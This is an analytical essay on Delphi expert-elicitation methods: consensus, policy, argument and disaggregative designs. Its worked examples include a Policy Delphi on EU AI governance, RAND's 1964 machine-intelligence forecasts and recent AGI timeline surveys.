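The rise in agreement among the dementia experts doesn't show that they deferred to one another, so the case against steadfastness is weaker than it seems. The steadfast view rejects changing an answer merely because a peer disagrees, but it allows an expert to change one on learning of a new survey or a flaw in an old one. Lalumera herself says that panellists take in one another's reasons over the rounds, which could be ordinary learning from evidence. People also converge without any feedback, as in RAND's 1964 test, and a panel can converge when only some of its members change their answers.

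It also doesn't show whether the panellists believed the final figures. Lalumera's argument makes acceptance plausible, but she acknowledges that a proper answer would require psychological research. Organisers could collect some of the evidence by asking panellists at the end what they personally think the answer is, and then what figure the panel should publish. If the panellists had only accepted the result, their answers to the second question would be much closer together than their answers to the first. Asking again privately some months later, when nobody was waiting for an agreed figure, would also help.

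Acceptance seems even more likely when experts disagree about theory. Ben might still think the chance is 10% but agree that a government should base its plans on 25%, because it needs a single figure and he knows he could be wrong. That would be a reasonable compromise, but it could easily mislead readers. They might take 25% as the considered opinion of everyone on the panel, or use it for a purpose Ben never had in mind.

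### Matching the method to the problem

Linstone and Turoff's 1975 collection includes a chapter in which Ian Mitroff and Murray Turoff argue that every Delphi study relies on a philosophy of inquiry, usually without saying so. They distinguish five, which they name after philosophers:

| Philosophy | What it relies on | When it is suitable | Type of Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockean | Observations and judgements that experts agree on | Experts already agree about the nature of the problem | Conventional Delphi that seeks consensus |
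| Leibnizian | A formal model | The problem is simple enough to model with confidence | None, though some researchers model Delphi itself |
| Kantian | Several models, each with its own data | The problem spans several fields | Delphi that collects different perspectives |
| Hegelian | Two opposing interpretations of the same data | Experts disagree about the nature of the problem | Policy Delphi |
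| Singerian | All of these, plus scrutiny of the inquirers' own aims and assumptions | The problem is important enough to justify the cost | None in 1975 |

Mitroff and Turoff thought that the original Delphi was almost a pure case of Lockean inquiry, because it takes experts' judgements as data and their agreement as the test of validity. They warned that the judgements that survive may be compromises, and that agreement can suppress debate when it is most needed. In their view, consensus-seeking Delphi suits panels whose members share a core of knowledge. When a problem involves several specialities, they recommended collecting alternatives first, citing a study of the steel industry as an example.

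Their best illustration of Hegelian inquiry comes from Richard Mason's work with a company, not from a Delphi study. The company's senior executives had split into two groups with opposing plans for its future. Mason interviewed both groups and displayed each assumption beside its opposite. He then went through the company's operating data, such as its profits and return on investment, and showed that every figure could support either plan. The executives realised that they had been arguing about their assumptions, not the data. Mason asked them for a new plan that covered both of the old ones, and they produced one.

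Mason's method would have suited Anna and Ben, who could have spent several rounds debating whether the trials had really succeeded. But Mason describes only one case, in which the executives had to agree on a plan, not a forecast. Each side could accept the new plan and still believe its own account of the company. A plan can also include something each side wants, whereas a probability halfway between two theories may be one that neither supports.

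Organisers who follow Mitroff and Turoff's advice also have to know what kind of disagreement they face before they choose a design. They may not find out until they have read the first round of reasons, and by then they may already have promised their sponsor a consensus. A Singerian Delphi, as Mitroff and Turoff describe it, would partly address this by involving the participants in the design and asking how the exercise had changed their thinking, but they admit that such a broad inquiry could be prohibitively expensive. They also mention a few studies that asked people how their real views differed from what they would say in public, which is close to the test that Lalumera's argument needs.

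### What experts can still agree on

Experts with different theories can usually agree on definitions, such as whether "in use" means one paying customer or a tenth of the market. Anna and Ben would then at least know they are forecasting the same thing.

They can also agree on what each theory implies. After two successful trials, both can accept that the probability is 74% if Anna's theory is right and 10% if Ben's is. They still disagree about how likely each theory is to be right. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 75% chance that her theory is right, and Ben thinks there is a 25% chance that Anna's theory is right. Anna's overall forecast is then 0.75 × 74% + 0.25 × 10%, or 58%, and Ben's is 26%. Readers learn much more from the two conditional forecasts and the chance each expert gives Anna's theory than from the average forecast of 42%, because they can see exactly where the experts disagree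 and substitute their own estimate of that chance.

Experts can then look for a test. Another laboratory trial would be a poor choice, since Ben would ignore it. He and Anna might even agree about how often future trials will succeed because, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, people can make the same predictions about future evidence while disagreeing about what explains it. A better test would involve manufacturing. Suppose they agree that production costs at a pilot factory have an 80% chance of halving within two years if Anna's theory is right, and a 20% chance if Ben's is. If costs do halve, Anna's confidence in her theory should rise from 75% to 92%, and Ben's confidence in it from 25% to 57%. If they don't, Anna's confidence should fall to 43% and Ben's to 8%. Either way, the gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 35.

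They should write down these probabilities before anyone knows the result. Otherwise, whoever is disappointed can decide afterwards that the factory was badly run. They might still say so after writing the probabilities down, and sometimes they'd be right, but they would have to explain why they hadn't thought of it earlier.

Finally, experts can agree on what to do without agreeing on a forecast. Suppose a city could spend 5 million euros preparing for the technology, and this would save 100 million if the technology is in use within ten years. At Anna's 74% the expected saving is 74 million, and at Ben's 10% it is 10 million, so both would recommend spending the money. If the preparations cost 20 million instead, only Anna would still recommend them, and the city would have to decide how much to trust each theory.

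## Designs that map disagreement instead of removing it

To decide how much to trust Anna's theory and how much to trust Ben's, a city needs to know what the two theories are, who holds them and why. Organisers of consensus studies often lose this information when they combine the answers into one figure. Some versions of Delphi are meant to keep it. The Policy Delphi collects opposing positions on what to do, the argument Delphi tests the reasons behind them, and the disaggregative Delphi sorts forecasts into several scenarios.

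### Policy Delphi

Turoff introduced the Policy Delphi in 1969 and published it the next year. He wanted it to produce the "strongest possible opposing views" about a policy. He thought policy questions have no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". An engineer can estimate how much traffic a congestion charge would prevent, but the estimate doesn't settle whether a city should have one. Turoff also assumed that decision-makers didn't want a panel to decide for them. A panel of 10 to 50 people would set out the options and arguments, and a smaller committee would use these to write the policy.

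The process has six stages:

1. The organisers decide what the issue is and how to word it.
2. The organisers and panellists list the possible policies.
3. The panellists take initial positions, which show where they disagree and which items are too minor to pursue.
4. People on each side of a disagreement give the facts and assumptions behind their position.
5. The whole panel rates these reasons.
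6. Everyone reconsiders the policies.

In principle this takes five rounds. Most organisers manage with three or four by listing the obvious issues and options themselves and asking for reasons at the start. But options that panellists add later then get less scrutiny than the organisers' own.

Panellists rate each policy for desirability and feasibility, and each reason for importance and for how confident they are that it is true. Suppose one panellist wants a congestion charge but thinks the council would never pass it, and another thinks the council would pass it but shouldn't. If the organisers had asked only for overall support, both might have given the same lukewarm answer. Panellists can also rate a reason they think is false as important because other people believe it. They may decline to judge, but each four-point scale has no neutral option because Turoff wanted people to think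 about an issue until they took a side.

The organisers have much more work than in a consensus study, where they can send back a median and a few comments. People with strong opinions write a lot, and Turoff expected the second questionnaire to be five to ten times as long as the first. He recommended at least two organisers, one who knows the subject but hasn't taken a side and one who can edit. The organisers have to recruit people from every side, summarise arguments they may dislike and point out which items have polarised the panel.

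A mixed panel may also need a briefing before it starts. In *The art in policy Delphi practice*, a review of 164 policy Delphi studies, Vicente Oliva (2026) warns that briefings can bias panellists and wants organisers to justify and document them. This matters especially when the dispute is about theory, because a briefing in one theory's terms could favour that theory before anyone answers a question.

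Turoff thought four or more rounds were worthwhile when participants felt strongly about the issue. People with strong views often assume at first that their opponents have misunderstood the problem, and write a few comments to correct them. They don't discover until the third questionnaire arrives that the other side also thinks it has good arguments. They then prepare their own arguments more carefully.

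To see which groups disagree, organisers can use a measure from the planner Jerry Schneider, which adds up the differences between the average ratings of every pair of subgroups:

polarisation = Σᵢ﹤ⱼ |x̄ᵢ − x̄ⱼ|

If officials give a policy an average rating of 1.5, academics 2 and business people 3.5, the polarisation is the sum of the differences between each pair of averages, 0.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 4. But if half the members of each profession choose 1 and the other half choose 4, every average is 2.5 and the polarisation is zero. Organisers who group people by profession could therefore miss a dispute between two schools of thought that have followers in every profession.

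A Policy Delphi can also exaggerate a disagreement. Without a neutral option, people who lean only slightly one way look like supporters or opponents. Turoff suggested recruiting a few devil's advocates, who may make the panel look more divided than the field it comes from. Sackman accused Delphi organisers of manufacturing agreement, but the organisers of a Policy Delphi could also manufacture disagreement. Turoff mentioned that sponsors occasionally don't want the panel to agree. He accepted that organisers could choose people who were unlikely to reach a consensus, but thought no honest study could guarantee the outcome.

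Two early studies had more ordinary flaws. In 1968, the National Industrial Conference Board asked 70 prominent Americans about the nation's main problems. The study seems to have met its sponsors' needs, but the staff kept the comments in full instead of summarising them, and Turoff found them "a little painful to wade through". In San Mateo County, California, about 80 local people rated many options for the county government. They proposed new options and found some agreement, but the organisers didn't explore why people disagreed, so the study offered no way to resolve the remaining disputes.

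### Argument Delphi

In 1970, RAND and the US Office of Emergency Preparedness ran a Policy Delphi on civil defence that came close to a written debate. Turoff reports that on some items panellists had to circle "should" or "should not" and develop the strongest arguments on each side. The first questionnaire had about 70 items, and the panel sent back about eight times as much material as it had received.

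The Finnish futures researcher Osmo Kuusi later developed the argument Delphi, which treats the arguments as the main result. A study of this kind might start from the claim that a technology will be in use within ten years, and go through these steps:

1. The experts say whether they accept the claim and give their best reasons for and against it.
2. The organisers merge duplicates and circulate the reasons without names.
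3. Everyone rates how likely each reason is to be true and how much it would matter if it were, and writes rebuttals.
4. The organisers circulate the rebuttals, and everyone rates the reasons again.

The organisers end up with a list of arguments, the ratings of each and the unanswered objections, though the forecasts may not have changed.

The two ratings help show what kind of disagreement the panel has. If Anna and Ben agree that falling production costs would matter, but only Anna believes costs are falling, they need better cost data. If they agree that the laboratory trials succeeded, but Anna thinks this matters a great deal and Ben thinks it hardly matters, more data on the trials won't help. They either weigh the same evidence differently or have different theories, and the organisers can ask what would make the trials matter to Ben.

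The facilitator has to shorten each argument without weakening it, and should ask the expert who made it to approve the new wording. A careless summary does more damage here than in a consensus study, because the sponsor is paying for the arguments themselves.

The ratings can still turn into a vote. If eight of ten experts share Anna's theory, they may rate Ben's best argument as unimportant, which puts it near the bottom of the list. The organisers can avoid this by reporting each camp's ratings separately. A camp that submits 12 weak arguments can also look stronger than a camp that submits one good argument. Because the panellists are anonymous, Ben can't question Anna directly, as he could in an adversarial collaboration, where opponents investigate their disagreement together.

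### Disaggregative Delphi

The disaggregative Delphi is for panels that disagree about numbers. Tapio (2003), in *Disaggregative policy Delphi*, used it to study Finnish transport policy with representatives of interest groups in the traffic sector. The representatives first saw how Finland's GDP, road traffic and carbon dioxide emissions from that traffic had changed between 1970 and 1996. They then estimated all three for 1997 to 2025, once for the future their organisation thought probable and once for the one it preferred. They also had to explain why each future would happen and which policies would bring it about. The first round was a fairly open questionnaire and the second a fairly structured interview.

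Tapio then used cluster analysis to group answers with similar values across the three variables. Finally, he attached the panellists' arguments to their clusters, so that each cluster became a scenario with reasons as well as figures.

*Climate and traffic* reports a two-round Finnish study of the same variables and describes six clusters. All six included future dematerialisation (roughly, less pollution for the same amount of activity), although Finland had seen little of it between 1970 and 1996. So even a panel that divides into six groups can share an assumption that the record does little to support. None of the six scenarios covers a future in which the old pattern continues, though a reader might assume they cover every plausible future.

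The facilitator has to make choices that a consensus study doesn't require. One is how to put money, kilometres and tonnes on a common scale, since this affects which answers count as close. Another is how many clusters to look for. Tapio acknowledges that the researcher ultimately has to choose this number, though he thinks cluster analysis makes the choice well argued.

A poor choice of clusters can make experts appear to be in opposing camps when they aren't. Suppose ten experts predict that traffic will grow by 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%. If the organisers ask for two clusters, a standard method will put the answers from 10% to 50% in one and those from 60% to 100% in the other, with averages of 30% and 80%. The experts who said 50% and 60% are now in different camps, although each is closer to the other than to most of their own camp. The two clusters account for 76% of the variance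 in the answers, which could be mistaken for good evidence of a split, but a plot would show that the ten answers are evenly spaced.

Clusters can also hide disagreement. In the interviews, Tapio found that panellists with similar figures occasionally had different background theories. For example, one panellist might expect emissions to stay level because fuel taxes will discourage driving, and another because engines will become cleaner. They would belong to the same cluster but give a government opposite advice about fuel taxes. The organisers therefore need to read the members' reasons within each cluster and divide it if those reasons are incompatible.

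### The future of European AI governance

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report a two-round Policy Delphi on how the European Union should govern AI. After testing possible questions at a meeting in Brussels, they invited 203 experts in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Only 12 answered both, so 29 took part in all. Most were academics, policymakers or members of NGOs and think tanks. Two participants in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

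The first questionnaire had 18 items. The experts rated eight statements about the future from 1 to 5 for both probability and desirability. Other items were for ranking risks or priorities, and nearly all had space for comments. The researchers then read the comments alongside the ratings to find recurring themes and opposing views.

The comments also exposed faulty questions. One item asked the experts to score the importance of five goals, but some treated it as a ranking and used each number only once, so the researchers left the item out of their results. Without the comments, they might have mistaken this confusion for a disagreement about goals.

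Another item asked experts to rank five priorities, and they barely agreed on the order. Average ranks ran from 2.81 for transparency and fairness to 3.14 for citizen participation, while random ranking would give each priority an average of about 3. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), is about 0.006 when calculated from the published totals. The difference is too small to support Ojanen and colleagues' suggestion that experts who have to choose put technical regulation ahead of citizen participation.

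The second questionnaire came three weeks after the first closed and had 12 items, mostly about specific policies. The researchers mentioned some general findings from the first round but didn't show the panel its full results or ask anyone to revise an answer. They also admitted new experts. They did this to collect a wider range of views, but by the usual definition the exercise was closer to two linked surveys than to a Delphi study.

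#### What counted as consensus

Ojanen and colleagues measured consensus by finding the two neighbouring answers that together had the most support. They called the consensus high if these two made up about 80% of the answers, medium at 70% and low at 60%. "Neutral" could be one of the two.

| Statement | Unlikely, undesirable or disagree | Neutral | Likely, desirable or agree | Consensus reported |
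|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on more capable AI models in the next few years | 45% | 41% | 14% | High |
| Such restrictions would be desirable | 24% | 29% | 48% | Low |
| The approach of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, will prove future-proof | 24% | 43% | 33% | Low |
| The EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation | 80% | 10% | 10% | High |
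| The EU should proactively regulate computing power and chips | 21% | 21% | 58% | None |

The top row counts as a high consensus because 41% chose "unlikely" and another 41% chose "neutral". The bottom row doesn't count as a consensus, although a majority agreed with the statement. Turoff left out the neutral option because neutral answers give organisers so little information about a policy debate, but here they helped to create a consensus. Ojanen and colleagues remark that the panel showed more consensus, "or at least neutrality", than they had expected, and their rule for defining consensus is part of the reason.

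Asking about probability and desirability separately worked better, because a single rating of support would have hidden the gap between what the experts hoped for and what they expected. For example, 86% of them thought it desirable to have robust global AI governance by the end of the decade, but only 27% thought it likely. They also rated new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance as more desirable than likely.

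#### Which disputes narrowed

We can't measure whether any dispute narrowed, because no question appeared in both rounds. A few subjects came up in both, and the experts came closest to progress on how to keep the AI Act up to date. In the first round, they were divided on whether its approach would last. In the second, 84% said it was important to give regulators enough resources to enforce it, which made this the highest-rated of six measures, ahead of defining AI without reference to particular technologies and letting companies test products under supervision.

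But the second question was easier to agree on, because an expert who thinks the Act will fail for lack of enforcement and one who thinks good enforcement will make it work would both rate resources as important. The panel agreed that the Act needs resources but did not settle whether it would get them.

The experts, who had disagreed about whether to restrict powerful models, still disagreed about safety in the second round. Their ratings of whether international cooperation should concentrate on the safety of the most advanced systems averaged 2.68 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.29. They were even more divided about a new international scientific body for AI, where the standard deviation was 1.57 and the middle half of the answers spanned three points.

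The panel may have agreed so strongly against self-regulation partly because it had few people from industry. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's make-up could have increased its faith in formal regulation.

#### Differences of fact, value and theory

The experts gave similar ratings for the overall risks of AI over the next two decades, with an average of 3.95 out of 5 and an interquartile range of zero. But their comments showed that some were concerned about harm to society in the near and medium term, and others about threats to human existence in the long term. One respondent wrote that safety was insufficient as a perspective and that concentrations of power were the major risk. A consensus study that asked only for the rating would have reported almost complete agreement and missed these differences.

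Some of the other disagreements were partly factual. One respondent hoped the EU could keep the AI Act up to date by amending it, but noted that past updates had been slow. Researchers can measure the speed of future amendments.

The dispute over whether law can keep up with AI goes deeper, because it mixes a difference in theory about what regulation does with a difference in values about what it should do. One policymaker argued that democratic decisions take time because lawmakers have to consult everyone affected, so governments may need faster ways of deciding. An academic replied, in effect, that regulation sets out the values that new technologies must conform to, and doesn't have to keep pace with them. The policymaker might see a five-year-old law as outdated, while the academic might see it as a standard that companies still had to meet.

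The experts also disagreed about what Europe's goals should be. One called for a European AI research centre with 100 billion euros of public funding over ten years, while another wanted Europe to leave the AI race and first ask what its citizens needed. More evidence about AI progress might change how much the centre should cost, but it wouldn't settle whether Europe should be in the race.

Sorting the comments like this involves some guesswork, because the researchers never put the opposing reasons back to the panel. Turoff's fifth stage would have required everyone to rate claims such as "regulation lags behind technology" for both truth and importance. The answers would have shown whether the academic rejected that claim or accepted it but thought it didn't matter.

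### When a decision-maker needs one answer

A transport minister who asks how much traffic to plan for may not welcome six scenarios, because someone has to settle on one number of lanes and one budget. If the panel won't choose, the minister can pick whichever scenario supports a decision already made. This is a serious objection to all of these designs, and a long, unranked list of arguments makes the problem worse.

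But a single figure from a deadlocked panel can misstate what the experts think. Suppose half of them expect traffic to stay the same for 20 years and the other half expect it to double. The average is growth of 50%, which nobody expects. A road built for 50% growth will be too big if the first group is right and too small if the second is. A minister who knew about both forecasts could buy enough land now for a wider road and build it only if traffic grew. Projections that divide a panel may therefore be valuable results, as Schmalz (2020) points out in a guide to the method.

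Sometimes a decision-maker needs a single number, for example to compare the expected costs of several projects. The organisers can collect private estimates after the panellists have discussed their reasons, as in the IDEA protocol, and publish the average beside the separate positions. They should also state how much weight the average gives to each position, so that a decision-maker who finds one theory more convincing can change the weights.

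Turoff thought one identifiable person should be responsible for each decision. That person could also decide how far to trust each theory, and would have to defend the choice in public.

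## Delphi forecasts of when AI capabilities will arrive

RAND was already using Delphi to forecast machine intelligence in 1963. Helmer's example of a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test comes from a larger exercise. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes that exercise in full. Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and just over half of those were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14.5 completed copies per round.

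### What the automation panel forecast

The automation panel first suggested developments. In the second round, members divided the probability of each development among future periods, and the researchers calculated the year in which each person's cumulative probability reached 50%.

The researchers first asked the panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter answered "never". In the third questionnaire, the researchers asked instead when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth, they explained that "comprehend" only meant responding to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. They also passed on a minority's argument that the machine would come sooner because problems such as general pattern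 recognition would already have been solved. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

This makes the item a weaker example of persuasion than Helmer's account suggests. Much of the apparent convergence came after the researchers replaced the original question with an easier one. The experts answered roughly the same question twice only in the last step, when the range fell from 40 years to 16, and the added definition may explain part of that change too. Gordon and Helmer present the item as an example of what they hoped rewording would do, but admit rewording didn't generally produce a better consensus.

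Across the four panels that could be compared, the final interquartile range was typically about 63% of the original. On the automation panel it was 73%, the smallest reduction of the four. After the feedback, the middle half of the answers still spanned, on average, about as many years as there were between 1964 and the median date. For an event with a median date of 2000, that range would typically run from about 1988 to 2024.

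Some items stayed in dispute. The automation panel's median date for linking a human brain directly to a computer to extend the person's intelligence was 2010, but the middle half of its answers ran from 1985 to 2600. The science panel's middle half for the same idea ran from 1990 to "never". The automation panel also disagreed about the consequences of its forecasts. Nearly everyone thought that automation would cause serious unemployment. A third expected social upheavals, while the majority thought governments could prevent the worst with measures such as retraining.

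Panellists rated ten of these measures, and the ones they considered effective and desirable were also the ones they expected to happen. Governments may be more likely to adopt good policies, but some panellists may also have forecast what they hoped for.

### How the dates turned out

| Development | Median date (middle half) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft | 1974 (1970–1977) | By the mid-1970s, computers tracked many aircraft, but not all |
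| Automated search of legal information | Mid to late 1970s | Lexis, a commercial legal database, opened in 1973 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | Mid to late 1970s | Common only from the late 2010s |
| Office and service automation displaces 25% of the workforce | Mid to late 1970s | Did not happen in that period |
| Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | 2020s |
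| Brain linked to a computer to extend intelligence | 2010 (1985–2600) | Experimental implants, mainly for patients |
| International agreements use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 (2018–2100) | None by 2026 |

The panel was much better at forecasting when machines would be able to find text than when they would be able to understand it. It also expected a machine with a high IQ to arrive before newspapers that people could receive electronically and print at home, but people were already reading newspapers on their home computers in the 1990s.

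Feedback made the forecast of machine intelligence worse. Machines reached roughly this level in the 2020s, close to the third questionnaire's upper quartile of 2025. By the fourth, the upper quartile had moved to 2000, so anyone who relied on the middle half of the answers would have ruled out the right decade. The argument about pattern recognition may have contributed. The panellists could find it convincing but had no way to test it, and pattern recognition turned out to be far harder than the minority thought.

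Gordon and Helmer recognised some of these weaknesses. They thought perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that panellists had answered questions outside their expertise. They also partly accepted the objection that their emphasis on medians and quartiles was unfair to "the far-out predictor", who might be right. They wrote that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and let the panel criticise those reasons, even if this took another round.

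### Where current AGI timelines come from

Researchers still use Delphi to study AI. In a 2025 article, Alon and colleagues reviewed 13 Delphi studies of AI's future, dating from 2014 to 2024. A three-round Delphi study of AI risks has involved 272 experts. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used Delphi to draw up a research agenda for forecasting AI progress. Their panel ranked the questions and methods that researchers should prioritise, but didn't estimate the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

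Most quoted AGI dates come from methods other than Delphi. RAND returned to the subject in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. It groups the main methods into expert surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolation from trends.

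The best-known expert surveys have a single round. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2060. In a similar survey in 2023, it was 2047. The respondents didn't see one another's answers before giving their own, so the 13-year shift can't be the kind of convergence that Delphi produces. Some of the shift may have come from asking different people, because the surveys didn't follow a fixed panel.

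Metaculus, a forecasting website, is closer to Delphi in that its users can usually see the community's current forecast and revise their own. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Some users were probably responding to new AI systems and some to the community forecast, and the median alone doesn't show how much each contributed to the change.

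Several methods agree on earlier dates, but their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Sarma and colleagues consider the general direction a fairly robust signal, but they have much less confidence in any particular year. Nobody has a record of accurate AGI forecasts, because AGI hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to expect AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked, though the evidence for this pattern is limited. The 2047 estimate falls within that range, since it was 24 years ahead when researchers gave it.

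### New events or other people's answers

An expert who changes a forecast between rounds may be responding to the panel or to the news. Between June 1963 and January 1964, nobody who answered both questionnaires in Gordon and Helmer's panel on war raised their estimate of the chance of a major war within ten years, and the median reduction was 20% of the original figure. Gordon and Helmer thought events during those seven months were the likely cause. They also listed the two months between rounds as a flaw in the study, partly because opinions could change simply over time.

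The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a modern attempt to follow such changes. Every month, it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. Most of its surveys ask new questions, so they aren't rounds in the Delphi sense. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the initial survey.

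The question asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, a technology of the epoch, is comparable to the rise of humans. Participants gave a probability for each level. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about nine months apart, the average expected level rose:

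| Group | First survey | Eighth survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. New events are a more natural explanation than convergence. If the groups had simply been moving towards one another, the experts' forecasts should have fallen, because they had started highest, but they rose.

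The average could have risen without any news about AI if people with unusual answers moved towards the most popular one, and more of them moved up than down. The organisers published the results of the first survey, so panellists could have read them before answering again. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome also grew from 38% to 53%, which fits this explanation.

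The averages changed little, but some individual forecasts changed more. Of the participants who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. If both groups were responding to the same nine months of AI progress, they interpreted it in opposite ways.

Organisers could run an experiment to separate the effect of feedback from that of events or further thought. They would randomly divide the panel, show only one half a summary of the answers, and later ask everyone again. Suppose both halves start with a median of 2050, then the half without feedback moves to 2046 and the other half to 2043. Events or further thought would account for four years of the seven-year shift in the half that saw the summary, and the summary would account for the other three. The organisers would have to delay publishing the first results so that the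 half without feedback couldn't look them up.

Important evidence can appear while a survey is still open, as happened when LEAP asked experts to forecast an AI benchmark. The benchmark comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take human experts. When the eighth survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR had found that a similar measure, based on 50% success, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the 80% measure grew at that rate from the Mythos result, it would pass eight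 hours in early 2027. An expert who answered on 10 May could therefore have had much better grounds for an early date than one who answered on 21 April, even if neither had seen anyone else's forecast.

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has revised its forecasts in both directions. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, sharply shortened the group's forecasts. All the update's authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the author who expected it soonest had put the odds of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding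 up research at one company. Their agreement isn't independent, because people who write forecasts together influence one another, but a wish to agree wouldn't by itself explain why the whole group moved to earlier dates.

### Different definitions of AGI

Two people who give different dates for AGI may be forecasting different things:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
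| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | An AI system meets the site's criteria, which are easier than many definitions | About 2033 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The first two rows come from the same survey, in which Grace and colleagues told people to consider feasibility and not adoption for both questions. This conflicts with Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that automating all labour takes longer because companies also have to put the technology to use. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. The wording seems to have led people to imagine different obstacles. A second round could help if the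 organisers showed everyone both questions and both medians, and asked them to explain the gap or change one of their answers.

LEAP's definition is more precise. The AI must be commercially available, cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. But panellists forecast when a majority of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so they must predict their colleagues' judgement as well as the technology.

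The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if it does. Together, these figures imply a probability of about 40% by 2050, which doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different experts, but it suggests that 2050 is several years too early as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not.

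Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasters often confuse: a capability first exists, companies adopt it widely, and it transforms society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may agree on the timing of all three stages. A panel's organisers could discover this after one round by asking for a date for each stage.

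### Different theories of progress

Agreeing on a definition doesn't settle the matter. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They sort the main positions by what each takes to be the obstacle:

| Theory | Main obstacle | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | Building larger versions of current systems | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
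| A few ingredients are missing | Finding targeted improvements to current methods | AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s |
| Current methods have fundamental limits | Discovering a new approach | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Diffusion is slow | Getting organisations to adopt and adapt to AI | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The last theory is compatible with any of the others, since someone can expect AGI soon and still think that offices, factories and regulators will take decades to adjust. LEAP's forecasts may show a mild version of this difference. Its superforecasters expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts do, and they also expect AGI slightly earlier, but they expect AI to have a slightly smaller effect on society by 2040. If LEAP had asked only about capabilities, the superforecasters would have seemed simply more optimistic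 about AI.

Higher benchmark scores may not bring these camps together, because both those who think scaling is enough and those who think something is missing expect scores to keep rising. Anna and Ben had the same problem with their laboratory trials. According to Sarma and colleagues, a more useful test would be whether far larger models can handle problems unlike anything in their training data, including problems that require many steps or an understanding of cause and effect. The experts would still have to agree on what counts as a new kind of problem, because a sceptic could attribute a good result to similar examples in the training data.

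The dispute about diffusion has the same difficulty. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which suggests that people adopt AI quickly. But when American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to rise. If AI has no visible effect on national productivity for several years, one economist can take this as evidence that AI isn't very useful, while another can see it as the normal delay before a large effect.

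In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Someone who expects slow diffusion would see this as an example of obstacles to adoption. Someone who expects rapid progress would reply that the tools were already out of date. Both could accept all of the trial's figures without changing their forecasts.

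Sarma and colleagues compare the field to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't share standards for what counts as evidence. If the comparison is right, showing panelists a summary of each other's dates would do little to settle the dispute, though they could at least learn from written reasons whether a colleague's early date depends on scaling or on an easier definition of AGI.

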